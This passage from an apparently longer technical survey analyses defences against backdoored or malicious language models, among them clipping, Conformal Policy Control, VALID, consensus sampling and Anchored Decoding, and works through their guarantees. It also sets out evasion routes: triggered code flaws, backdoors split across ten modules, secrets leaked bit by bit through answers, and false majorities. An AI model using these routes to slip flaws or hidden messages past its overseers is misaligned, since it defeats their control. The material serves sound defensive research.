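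The formula is hard to apply to whole texts because summing the smaller of the two probabilities over every possible text is infeasible. The clipping loop avoids this sum. It draws texts from p₁ until it accepts one, accepting each text y with probability min(1, p₂(y)/p₁(y)), and its output has exactly the CP-Δ distribution. This is smooth-CP-k with p₁ as the capable model, p₂ as the reference and β = 1. The loop takes 1/(1 − TV) draws on average, which is also the factor in the ratio bound, so it is slow when the guarantee is weak. Applying the formula token by token, as in these experiments, avoids the repeated draws but produces a different distribution over texts, and its bound weakens as the text gets longer.

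The method also assumes that each work appears in only one half. If a work can appear in as many as three files, splitting the data into four parts instead of two guarantees that at least one part doesn't contain it. The combined model then takes the smallest of four probabilities. The overlap shrinks with each part added, so the factor grows. Finding all the files that quote a work is a separate and probably harder problem.

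### Choosing the cap from a harm budget

Developers are more likely to know how much harm they can tolerate, such as rule violations in at most 20% of actions, than whether β should be 2 or 200. Conformal Policy Control starts from that tolerance, α, and finds a β to match. It chooses among the clipped distributions described above.

The method needs a safe policy, p, whose average loss is already at most α. The loss is a score between 0 and some maximum B. If the only concern is whether an action breaks a rule, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The method also needs calibration data, which consist of actions the safe policy took and their measured losses.

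Those actions came from p, whereas the developer wants to know how much harm the clipped policy q would do. Both distributions are known, so the program can reweight the data. If q makes an action three times as likely as p does, that action counts three times. The program then searches for β:

1. Start with a very small β, for which q is practically the safe policy.
2. Compute the weighted average loss on the calibration data, adding one imaginary action with the maximum loss B and the largest weight that any action could have.
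3. If the average is at most α, move to the next larger β and repeat.
4. Stop at the first β that fails, and use the one before it.

With 99 calibration actions, four of them violations, the estimate at the smallest β is (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. As β grows, q becomes more like m. If m makes the kinds of action that broke the rule more likely, the weights on those four violations increase, and so does the estimate.

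Steps 2 and 4 are cautious because if a developer estimated the risk for every β and picked the largest that looked safe, the choice would favour values whose estimates happened to be too low. The risk also may not rise steadily with β, so the search requires every smaller value to have passed too.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

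where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if a different example replaced one of the calibration examples. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theorem holds for a finite amount of data and makes no assumptions about how m was trained. It does assume exact weights. When the data come from several rounds of earlier policies, those weights are too expensive to compute, so the working version treats all past actions as draws from a single mixture.

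The theorem limits expected loss, averaged over prompts and over possible calibration sets, so it gives no guarantee for any particular prompt. More importantly for sabotage, it covers only measured loss. A flaw that nobody recognises gets a loss of zero and has no effect on β. The theorem also can't guarantee very low rates of harm, because the imaginary action alone contributes at least B/(n + 1) to the estimate, where n is the number of calibration examples. With 99 examples the estimate can't go below 1%, and a target of one in a billion would take about a billion examples.

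The clipped policy still satisfies a ratio bound with factor β/Z on every prompt, and that bound covers unrecognised harms. But the developer doesn't choose this factor, and it could be large. The factors can also multiply over successive rounds, because the method allows each new policy to use the previous round's clipped policy as its reference. After twenty rounds with a factor of 1.5 each, the bound relative to the original safe policy has a factor of about 3,300.

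Two of the three experiments in the paper's main text use clipping. The other tests the search procedure alone, on claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo made in answers to medical questions. The procedure sets a confidence cutoff, and a program deletes every claim below it. The experiment used 20 targets, between 0.5% and 10%, for the share of remaining claims that are false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, that share was at or below the target in all 20 cases. The procedure also kept at least as many true claims as either of the two alternatives that Prinster and colleagues tried.

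In the second experiment, a program chooses which records to learn from next, and some choices violate an artificial constraint. The data described robot arms (8,192 records), aircraft wing sections (1,503) and healthcare use (33,005). With a target violation rate of 20%, clipping controlled violations while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than without clipping.

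In the third experiment, a small language model proposed improved sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design where some sequences are infeasible. Without clipping, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Clipping held it to the chosen target, and with α above 0.6 it led to slightly better sequences than no clipping, probably because fewer proposals were wasted. A 60% failure rate is fine if each failure only wastes one test. These experiments are good evidence that the method controls frequent, measurable failures, but they don't show how well it would control rarer ones.

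### A reference that never sees the prompt

All of these methods compare the two models on the same prompt, which is a weakness if an attacker writes the prompt. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training) also raises the baseline risk p(U), the ratio bound allows the deployed model's risk to rise too. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a reference that doesn't depend on the prompt.

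Their aim is to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject. They train a small "guide" model, G, exclusively on text from that subject. G gives every text a probability, G(y), that doesn't depend on what the user asked. Their method, VALID, draws an answer from the capable model and accepts it if

log(m(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N,

where x is the prompt and N is the number of tokens in the answer. If it rejects T draws in a row, it abstains.

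The threshold k·N grows with the length of the answer because log-ratios do too. Chen and colleagues observed roughly linear growth for CP-Δ, on a language model fine-tuned on medical abstracts. Emde and colleagues explain the scaling with an artificial example in which the capable model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the text is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The log-ratio is 1 bit per token for on-topic text and 3.3 bits per token for off-topic text. A fixed threshold of 10 bits would reject every on-topic answer longer than 10 tokens and accept off-topic answers of up to three tokens. A threshold of 2 bits per token separates on-topic from off-topic answers at any length.

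The guarantee follows almost immediately. VALID can return y only if m(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y), and the left side is the chance of drawing y on any one try. With at most T tries, the probability of returning y is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y).

This expression doesn't depend on x, so the limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. In the example with k = 2 and T = 1, the limit for an off-topic text of 10 tokens is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. The probability that the capable model alone would produce that text is one in 10 billion. Longer off-topic texts have lower limits because 4 × 0.01 is below 1.

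Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters, and the capable models had 2 or 8 billion. When k was set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts for each subject had a limit below one in 10 billion. For medical questions, the limit on the typical off-topic text was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the capable model assigned to that text on an ordinary prompt.

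Stricter limits make VALID wrongly reject more answers. The medical model answered 73.4% of questions correctly on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if VALID would also accept the full written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000 on every off-topic test text, and to 47.7% with a limit of one in 10 billion.

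### One text or a whole set?

VALID's certificate is much weaker than it first appears, because those limits apply to single texts. Emde and colleagues use "domain certificate" to mean the highest limit on any one text in a test set of off-topic texts, which doesn't limit the overall chance that the model produces an off-topic text.

They give the example of a system that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response from the test set per year, and they recommend a limit of about one in a billion. Ten requests per second is about 315 million a year, so any one listed text would appear less than once a year on average. But if the list holds a thousand texts, each with that limit, the total could reach 315 a year. A real harmful set also includes every unlisted wording of every harmful answer.

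An ordinary ratio bound doesn't have this problem, because the same R applies to every text and adding up gives R·p(U). VALID's factor varies with length, so the probabilities have to be summed separately for each length. For harmful texts of N tokens, the total probability is at most 2^(kN)·T times the guide's total probability for such texts. The k that best separated on-topic from off-topic medical text was 5.35. At that value, 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁷, or about 10³², for answers of 20 tokens. The guide's total for off-topic answers of that length would have to be well below 10⁻³² for the bound to be informative, which is too small to check by sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on the whole set is intractable, so they bound single texts instead.

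The guide also has to assign a low probability to the harmful output. A guide trained only on medical papers does this for bomb-making instructions, but not for a wrong dose. Emde and colleagues expect that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Ignoring the prompt also causes errors. In their tax chatbot example, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible answer to one about showering, and VALID might accept it for both. So VALID can help keep a chatbot on topic, but it can't be relied on to catch bad answers within that topic.

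### Try again, abstain or hand over

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees | Average draws | If draws keep failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-k, smooth-CP-k | Capable model and one or more references | Ratio bound, β/Z | 1/Z | Keeps drawing |
| CP-Δ | Two models trained on separate data | Ratio bound, 1/(1 − TV) | 1/(1 − TV) | Keeps drawing |
| Conformal Policy Control | Capable model, safe policy and measured losses | Expected loss of about α | 1/Z or β/Z | Keeps drawing |
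| VALID | Capable model and a guide trained on one subject | 2^(kN)·T·G(y) for each text | At most T | Abstains |

In the table, Z is the share of draws from the capable model that the method accepts. All of these methods need the models' exact probabilities, so a developer who can only buy finished text from another company can't use them. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, needs only the texts and a way to score them. Computing a reference's probability for a finished text is usually much faster than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens at once, so most of the extra time is spent generating draws that are then discarded.

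The last column of the table matters most for safety. Suppose the tampered coding model from the previous section gets a request containing its trigger phrase, and the reference would write the flaw once in a billion times. With β = 2, the clipping loop accepts at most two draws in a billion. But every draw is flawed, so a loop with no limit on draws always returns a flawed program, after at least 500 million draws on average. The ratio bound β/Z still holds, but only because β/Z is at least a billion.

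In practice, somebody would stop the program long before that, which makes it safe. If the program abstains after T rejected draws, the chance of returning y is at most T·β·p(y), whatever Z is. With T = 5 and β = 2, the factor is at most 10 on every prompt, so the chance of returning a flawed program for the tampered request is at most 10 in a billion. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues also relies on abstaining when its models don't agree.

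Abstentions are rare when the two models mostly agree. In the earlier example with Z = 0.7, the model abstains 30% of the time with a single try, and the factor is exactly 2. Allowing three tries reduces abstentions to 2.7% but raises the factor to 2.78.

A developer who can't accept any abstentions can have the program return a draw from the reference p whenever the first draw from m fails. The output distribution is then min(m(y), β·p(y)) + (1 − Z)·p(y), which is at most (β + 1 − Z)·p(y). The factor is below β + 1 on every prompt, and the program never needs more than two draws. In the example the factor is 2.3, compared with 2.86 for the loop that keeps trying. On the tampered request it is 3. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation program does something similar when it leaves a decision to the human. On prompts where the two models disagree strongly, however, users mostly get the weaker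 model's answer, and these may well be the prompts for which the developer wanted the stronger model.

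## What if nobody knows which model is the safe one?

The methods in the previous section need a reference that has already been judged safe. A developer may instead have several models, perhaps from different companies, and believe that most of them are safe without knowing which ones. Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for this case. The developer supplies k models and a number s, and assumes that at least s of the models are safe. The other k − s may be safe, unreliable or malicious.

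### Why not take the average?

The simplest way to combine k models is to pick one at random for each request. The probability of each answer is then the average of the probabilities the k models give it. But if one of three models always plants a flaw, the combined model plants one at least a third of the time, however safe the other two are.

Training a new model with a KL penalty towards each of the existing ones has a similar weakness. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Defense via Consensus* that two such penalties, on their own, average the two models' distributions. The average is an arithmetic mean or a rescaled geometric mean, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. If one model gives a flaw a probability of 10% and the other gives it one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 5%. The rescaled geometric mean is at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the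 safer model's probability.

The median is much harder to move. Here are three models and three possible answers, of which C is harmful.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

The medians add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 turns them into a distribution that gives A 44%, B 56% and C nothing.

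When a majority of the models are safe, the median for any answer lies between the lowest and the highest probability that the safe models give it. A malicious minority can raise its own probability for C as far as it likes without pushing the median above that range. The highest safe probability is at most the sum of the safe ones, and the medians add up to at least the safe models' overlap (0.9 here). The risk of the median distribution is therefore at most

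(sum of the safe models' risks) / (overlap of the safe models).

This guarantee is useful only if the safe models' overlap is large, and nobody can calculate that overlap without knowing which models are safe. There is also no known efficient way to sample from the median distribution.

### The algorithm

Consensus sampling avoids both problems. It also takes a whole number R, the most rounds it may run.

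1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models and sort the results.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s lowest) / (average of all k).
4. Otherwise go back to step 1. After R failed rounds, abstain.

The fraction in step 3 can't exceed 1, because the s lowest values can't have a higher average than the full set. It is near 1 when the models assign y similar probabilities and near 0 when a few models account for most of y's average probability. Each round requires one draw and k probability calculations.

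With s = 2, the example works out as follows.

| Answer | Chance of drawing it | Average of the two lowest | Chance of accepting it | Chance that a round returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.20 | 67% | 0.20 |
| B | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.25 |
| C | 0.333 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The third and fifth columns match because the chance of drawing y is the average over all k models, which cancels the denominator in step 3. A round therefore returns y with probability g(y), the average of the s lowest probabilities of y. The algorithm never returns C because g(C) = 0. A round returns some output with probability Z, the sum of g(y) over all outputs. Here Z = 0.45, so five rounds all fail with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

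Real safe models would give C some tiny probability. If Models 1 and 2 each produce it one time in a billion, five rounds return it about two times in a billion, while the mixture still returns it a third of the time.

### A ratio bound for every group at once

In symbols, the consensus robustness of Kalai and colleagues (R-robustness for short) requires, for every set of outputs U,

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s models with the lowest risk for U).

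Consensus sampling satisfies this with R equal to the number of rounds. The proof is short.

1. Each round returns y with probability g(y), and there are at most R rounds, so q(y) ≤ R · g(y).
2. Take any group S of s models, and let p_S(y) be the average probability they give to y. The s lowest probabilities can't average more than those of S, so g(y) ≤ p_S(y) and q(y) ≤ R · p_S(y).
3. Adding up over the outputs in U gives q(U) ≤ R · p_S(U).
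4. This holds for every group S, including the s models that are safest with respect to U.

Step 2 is an ordinary ratio bound with p_S as the reference. With five models and s = 3 there are ten groups, and the algorithm satisfies all ten ratio bounds at once. One of those groups consists entirely of safe models, and the developer doesn't have to know which one. The safest group can differ between harms or between prompts. To get a backdoor through, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

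The developer has to choose s correctly. If two of the three models always answer C and the developer still sets s = 2, the two lowest probabilities for C are about 0 and 1, so every round returns C half the time. The cautious choice is s = 1, which compares the risk with that of the single safest model but makes abstentions much more common, as the tests below show. CP-Δ is essentially the s = 1 case with two models.

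The proof also assumes that the models report their probabilities accurately. One can check that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, but the analysis doesn't cover an adversary that manages to misreport them.

Kalai and colleagues don't expect the bound to help much against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may already have something like a 5% chance of working on today's models, and a limit of ten times that, or 50%, gives little protection.

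### How often does it abstain?

The exact abstention rate is (1 − Z)^R. Malicious models can lower Z by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would write. If Model 3 were a copy of Model 1, Z would be 0.95 and five rounds would almost never all fail. Model 3 instead puts all its probability on C, which cuts Z to 0.45 and raises the abstention rate to 5%.

The abstention theorem limits this damage when more than half of the models are safe. Among the safe models, find the k − s + 1 that overlap the most, and call their overlap Δ. Then

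abstention rate ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R.

For three models with s = 2, Δ is the overlap between the two safe models. In the example it is 0.9, so the probability of abstaining is at most (1 − 0.45)⁵, whatever distribution Model 3 has. The Model 3 in the example reaches this limit exactly.

The theorem relies on a counting argument. For any answer, at most k − s models give it more than the s-th lowest probability. Any group of k − s + 1 models therefore contains at least one that doesn't, so the s-th lowest probability is at least the lowest one in the group. The s-th lowest probabilities sum to at least Δ over all answers, so Z is at least Δ/s. All the models in the group must be safe, which requires s to be more than half of k. With four models and s = 2, two malicious models can give zero probability to every answer the safe models would give. The two lowest probabilities for each of those answers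 are then zero, so the algorithm can't return any of them. The risk bound doesn't require a majority, so malicious models that outnumber the safe ones can stop the system from answering, but they can't raise its risk above the bound.

More rounds reduce abstentions but loosen the guarantee. If the two safe models overlap by only 0.2, each round may fail 90% of the time. It then takes 22 rounds to reduce abstentions to 10% and 44 to reduce them to 1%.

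The true ratio is often smaller than R because it also can't exceed 1/Z. In the example, 1/Z is 2.22, and at R = 5 the algorithm's actual factor is 2.11. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method has a better trade-off between the worst-case factor and how often it abstains. Any different distribution that always answers must give some answer y a probability above g(y)/Z, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Measured against the s models that give y the lowest probabilities, its factor is therefore above 1/Z. Abstaining part of the time reduces the factor in proportion, so the same argument covers methods that abstain. Any method that abstains no more often than consensus sampling has a larger worst-case factor, unless it has the same output distribution. This result is for the worst case over which s models are safe, so a developer with some evidence about which ones to trust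 could do better.

### How much of a secret can get out?

The limit of log(R + 1) bits on what an answer can reveal about a secret comes from comparing consensus sampling with a different procedure that has the same results:

1. Draw R answers, using only the safe models.
2. Go through them in order and accept each y with probability g(y)/p_S(y), where S is the safe group.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or abstain if there is none.

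Each round again returns y with probability g(y), so this procedure's outputs are indistinguishable from the real one's. The malicious models did not help write the R answers. They can influence only which one is returned, if any, and a choice among R + 1 possibilities carries at most log(R + 1) bits. At R = 5 the limit is about 2.6 bits. Even at R = 1 it is one bit, because a malicious model can signal by making the system abstain.

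A total variation bound has no such limit. A model with δ = 0.01 can copy the reference in 99 answers out of 100 and put an entire secret, however long, into the remaining one. For a 20-digit card number, this averages about two-thirds of a bit per answer, less than 2.6 bits, but one answer in a hundred reveals the whole number. Under the ratio bound with R = 5, the probability that an answer reveals it is at most 5 in 10²⁰ if the safe models could produce the number only by chance. The average also grows with the length of the secret, so a million-bit file leaks at 10,000 bits per answer if the answers are long enough to hold it.

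### Tests on images and text

Kalai and colleagues ran two experiments. One was a simulation on the 64-bit hypercube, the set of all strings of 64 zeros and ones. This set has about 18 quintillion strings, too many to list, so the algorithm had to work from samples and probabilities, as it would with a real model. The other experiment used 30 image prompts. The plain mixture was unsafe a third of the time. Consensus sampling was never unsafe, and its abstention rate fell from 37% to 0% as R rose.

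Thirty prompts is a small test. If we count each prompt as one trial, zero unsafe results in 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 12%. The interval for the mixture is 17% to 53%, and the interval for the 37% abstention rate is 20% to 56%. The adversary was also simple. The mixture failed a third of the time, as we would expect if one model in three misbehaved on every prompt, and such a model is easy to outvote. A subtler adversary would favor harmful outputs to which the safe models also give some probability. The theorem covers that case, but the experiment gives little evidence about it.

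Text has been harder. Narang and colleagues tried consensus sampling on language models they had fine-tuned on data with unwanted side effects. In one test, both models had learned to end every reply with a joke, and each had learned to open with its own code word. With s = 1 and up to 64 rounds, the algorithm abstained on all 64 requests. Neither model would write the other's code word, so no complete answer was likely under both.

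In another test, four models had all learned to label the intent behind short requests, and one to three of them had also learned to give bad medical advice. The algorithm had 20 rounds per request, and an automated judge rated the medical answers.

| Models trained on bad advice | s | Medical answers returned, of 80 | Rated bad | Intent labels returned, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 326 |
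| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 321 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 325 |
| 1 | 3 | 78 | 1 | 360 |

With s = 1, a low probability from any one of the four models can block an answer. This hardly matters for short labels in a fixed format, where about 90% of requests got an answer, but it blocks nearly every paragraph of medical advice. Setting s = 3 solves the problem, though conditions were favourable because the three benign models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed.

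The formal guarantee was also nearly useless in that last row. On their own, the three benign models gave bad advice in 3, 5 and 2 of 80 answers, an average of 4.2%. Multiplying that by R = 20 gives a limit of 83% on the rate of bad advice. The observed rate of one in 80 is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why it was so low.

### Can models be made to agree?

Low overlap is the most serious practical objection to consensus sampling. Kalai and colleagues point out that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap on long texts even between models trained in the same way. Two models that differ only in how often they use semicolons will overlap less and less over a few pages. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model adapts to what it has already written. Once the first half of a text follows one punctuation convention, both models may well continue it, so the overlap need not shrink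 as fast as one might fear.

They also offer several ways to raise the overlap:

- Ask for constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula or the name of a species.
- Use one language model under several different system instructions, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm.
- Let the large models write short hints for a small, less capable model, which produces the actual answer. The large models can also check that answer at the end.
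- Have every model aim for the small model's distribution restricted to good answers. For a mathematical theorem, these would be the valid proofs, which the small model would rarely find alone.
- Train the large models to stay close to the small one while meeting other standards of quality.

The hints need some care, because a ratio bound relative to a small model given a hint doesn't protect against whatever the hint causes that model to write.

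Another option is to accept outputs more readily by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. This makes abstentions far rarer when overlap is low, but it weakens the ratio bound to 2^L · R and lets up to L more bits leak. At R = 5 and L = 10, the ratio bound is 5,120. Kalai and colleagues defend such loose settings by arguing that an adversary who has never seen the safe models' distributions will probably overlap with them very little, and so can't exploit the looser bound. That argument is plausible for an outsider, but less so for an attacker who can download the safe models.

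Narang and colleagues instead check for agreement at every token, so the system can drop a disputed word without discarding the whole answer. One of their rules starts from the model as it was before fine-tuning and changes a token's probability only if all the fine-tuned models moved it in the same direction. With three of the four models trained on bad advice, the system using this rule answered every request, and the judge rated 3 of 80 medical answers bad, compared with 34 for a single model trained on all the data together. Intent accuracy was about 87%, as good as the individual models'. But the rule falls back on the original model wherever the fine-tuned models disagree, so it works only if the original model is safe, and it lacks consensus sampling's guarantee for the whole answer.

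More overlap does not prevent failures that the models share. Some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers, and consensus sampling will pass on an answer that all the models would give. Narang and colleagues tested a version of this with a rule that gives each token the third-highest of the probabilities assigned by four models, so a token can get a high probability when only three models favor it. With one, two and three models trained on bad advice, the number of bad answers out of 80 was 1, 13 and 36. The researchers also warn that one supplier could pose as several to create a false majority.

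The natural way to reduce shared failures is to use models from different groups, since they are more likely to fail independently. But these models are also less likely to write the same sentences, so their output distributions tend to overlap less.

Requiring the models to agree also discards answers that only the best model could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the best model might be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that looked like the most elegant design available when the US standards agency adopted it, but turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

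### Answering every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, released in December 2025, proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It assumes that more than half of the models are safe and that an adversary fully controls the rest. For the first R rounds, it runs consensus sampling and also records each rejected answer. If every round fails, it takes the s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these answers, it sums the k − s highest probabilities assigned by the models, and it returns the answer with the largest sum.

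This fallback adds a term to the guarantee:

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper treats the added term as negligible, because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true when Z is reasonably large. If Z is one in a million, as it could easily be for long texts, then after 100 rounds the algorithm reaches the fallback 99.99% of the time. The limit is then essentially ρ(U), and the proof says only that ρ(U) lies between 0 and 1.

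The fallback's final step also favours answers to which a few models give very high probability, and those models can be the malicious ones. In the example with three models, k − s is 1, so the fallback chooses the answer with the highest probability from any single model. Model 3 gives C a probability of 1, so C wins whenever it is one of the two finalists, which happens if at least four of the five rejected draws were C. As a result, Reliable Consensus Sampling returns C on about 1.7% of requests, while ordinary consensus sampling never does.

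The paper's experiments used output distributions from three small models on two sets of harmful requests, and simulated the unsafe models by distorting those distributions. The main measure is the safe rate, the share of requests for which the final answer came from a safe model. It averaged 12.6% with consensus sampling and 77.4% with the new method. But the safe rate counts abstentions as failures, and the comparison between the two methods changes when abstentions are counted separately from answers that came from unsafe models.

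| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe / unsafe / abstained | Reliable Consensus Sampling: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4% / 7.8% / 71.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% / 11.7% / 72.5% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% / 15.6% / 83.0% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

In all three settings, the new method returned more answers from unsafe models than consensus sampling did, and in two of them it returned about twice as many. It is clearly more useful, and when the unsafe models collude, a much larger share of its answers comes from safe models. Neither column measures harm directly, since an unsafe model can produce a harmless answer. But when a planted flaw does its damage the first time someone runs the program, it would be better to abstain than to give the extra answers.

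## What happens over long outputs and many queries?

A ratio bound with R = 8 is strict when it applies to a whole answer, but it allows almost anything when it applies separately to every token of that answer. How much a guarantee limits the model over a long text or many requests therefore depends on how the bound accumulates.

### From tokens to texts

Suppose a developer enforces a ratio bound at each token, so that after any given beginning, no next token is more than R times as likely under the deployed model as under the reference. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so for a text of T tokens the factors multiply:

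q(y) ≤ R^T · p(y).

A factor of 1.01 per token allows a factor of about 21,000, or 14.4 bits, over 1,000 tokens. To keep the factor for the whole text at 8, the developer would have to limit the factor for each token to about 1.002.

Total variation bounds add instead. Suppose one text is generated from the model and one from the reference, with the draws linked so that the tokens match as often as possible. If the bound is δ per token, then while the texts still agree, their next tokens differ with probability at most δ. Over T tokens, the texts therefore differ with probability at most T · δ, which also bounds the total variation distance between whole texts. With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, this bound is 1, which is vacuous because total variation distance never exceeds 1. A tighter bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model reaches it if at every position it gives a total probability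 of 0.001 to tokens that the reference never uses.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts drawn from q. A limit of 0.01 bits per token therefore gives at most 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, although the log-ratio of an individual text can be much higher.

The table applies these limits to programs of 1,000 tokens, with a flaw that the reference plants once in a billion programs.

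| Limit per token | Limit over 1,000 tokens | Flawed programs allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.01 | Ratio of 21,000 | 21 |
| KL divergence of 0.01 bits | 10 bits | about 370,000 |
| Total variation of 0.001 | 0.63 | about 630,000 |

Even the 21 is too pessimistic for many flaws. If the flaw sits in a single token and the other tokens don't affect its probability, only that token's factor applies, so the flaw becomes at most 1.01 times as likely. The full factor of 21,000 is possible only when all thousand tokens contribute to the harm, as with a weakness that only looks natural after many small design choices.

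Exact copying involves every token, but the reference may produce a 1,000-token passage with a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so another 14.4 bits make no practical difference.

### One bad answer, or several that fit together

Over many queries, the result depends on the kind of harm. If a single answer does all the damage, the expected numbers add, so N answers contain at most N · R · p(U) harmful ones on average. Suppose a coding assistant writes ten billion programs a year, with R = 8 and a baseline risk p(U) of one in a billion. On average, the reference would have written about 10 flawed programs, and the assistant writes at most 80. The bound stays at 8 times the reference's number however many programs people request. If the baseline varies between prompts, the sum of the baselines replaces N · p(U).

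Suppose a company orders ten modules of a system in separate requests. Each module can use an unusual but legitimate setting, which the reference chooses 10% of the time. The system has a backdoor only if all ten modules use it. With the reference, this happens in one system in ten billion. With R = 8 per module, the deployed model may choose the setting 80% of the time, and then 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of systems have the backdoor. This rate is 8¹⁰ (over a billion) times the baseline, although every module satisfies its bound and looks fine to a reviewer.

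In general, a harm that needs N answers together can become R^N times as likely. To guarantee a factor of at most 8 for the whole system, the developer would have to limit each of the ten modules to a factor of about 1.23.

A small R only slows such an attack. In Cohen's construction, a user recovers the training data bit by bit, and each answer is slightly more accurate than a coin flip. When the budget of bits allowed per answer is small, this advantage is proportional to the budget. The number of queries needed to determine one bit of the data therefore grows with the inverse square of the budget, so halving the budget only quadruples the queries needed.

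Hidden messages also accumulate across answers, which Kalai and colleagues list among the limitations of consensus sampling. Their limit of log(R + 1) bits applies to each answer, so at R = 5 it no longer rules out leaking a 67-bit card number after 26 answers.

The obvious remedy is to set a joint budget for related answers. In differential privacy, the ε values of successive releases add up, and the data holder stops when the total reaches a set limit. This would be harder for a chatbot provider, which would have to know which queries are related, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

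### When each prompt depends on earlier answers

The R^N limit still holds when users read each answer before writing the next prompt, as they usually do. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the user's prompts and the model's answers. If we compare the same user talking to q and to p, the prompt probabilities are identical and cancel, leaving one ratio, q(y|x)/p(y|x), for each prompt x in the conversation.

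The cancellation therefore works only if the bound holds at every prompt a conversation could reach. Mironov states the composition rule for privacy with the same condition. The second mechanism may depend on the first one's output, provided it meets its own limit for every possible value of that output.

A single exceptional prompt, such as one containing the tampered coding model's trigger phrase, is enough to break the bound. The model may produce such a prompt itself if a program pastes each answer into the next prompt, since a trigger phrase in one answer then becomes part of the next prompt.

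### Why the square-root saving doesn't carry over

Privacy researchers have a better rule than plain multiplication. If each of T steps is ε-differentially private, the "advanced composition" theorem that Mironov quotes gives (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy for the whole sequence, for any δ′ above zero, with

ε′ = ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1).

For small ε, the first term dominates, and it grows only with the square root of T. With a factor of 1.01 per step, 1,000 steps and a δ′ of one in ten billion, the total factor is about 9.3 instead of 21,000. If this applied to ratio bounds, it would limit the probability of our one-in-a-billion flaw to 9.4 in a billion.

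Unfortunately, the saving needs the limit in both directions. In differential privacy, the logarithm of q(y)/p(y) lies between −ε and ε for every output. Adding the KL divergences in the two directions gives

KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q) = Σ (q(y) − p(y)) · ln(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ ε · Σ |q(y) − p(y)| ≤ ε · (e^ε − 1).

The last step holds because the larger of the two probabilities is never more than e^ε times the smaller. At ε ≈ 0.01, the average log-ratio per step is therefore at most about 0.0001, a hundredth of the largest log-ratio a single step can have. Over a long sequence, most of the positive and negative log-ratios cancel, and the remaining random fluctuation grows with the square root of the sequence's length.

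A one-sided bound allows a model whose log ratios never cancel across tokens. Suppose that at every position the reference chooses among 101 equally likely tokens, while the deployed model never uses one of them and chooses equally among the other 100. Every token it writes is then exactly 1.01 times as likely as under the reference, so the log ratio grows by the full log R at each step. After 1,000 tokens, every text the model can produce is 21,000 times as likely as under the reference. We could still claim a factor of 9.3, but only with a δ of 0.9996.

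Switching to KL or another Rényi divergence doesn't help here. The ratio is the same for every output the model produces, so all these measures equal log R. Any filter that rejects one option in 101 and redraws behaves this way, so the example isn't unusual. The model would fail differential privacy at the first token, because the reference sometimes produces a token that the model never produces.

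### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, the method of He and colleagues, starts from a budget for the whole text and divides it among the tokens. It runs two models side by side: a capable model m, which may have memorised copyrighted books, and a safe model p, trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it looks for the distribution q that is closest to the capable model without straying too far from the safe one:

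minimise KL(q‖m) subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ k_t,

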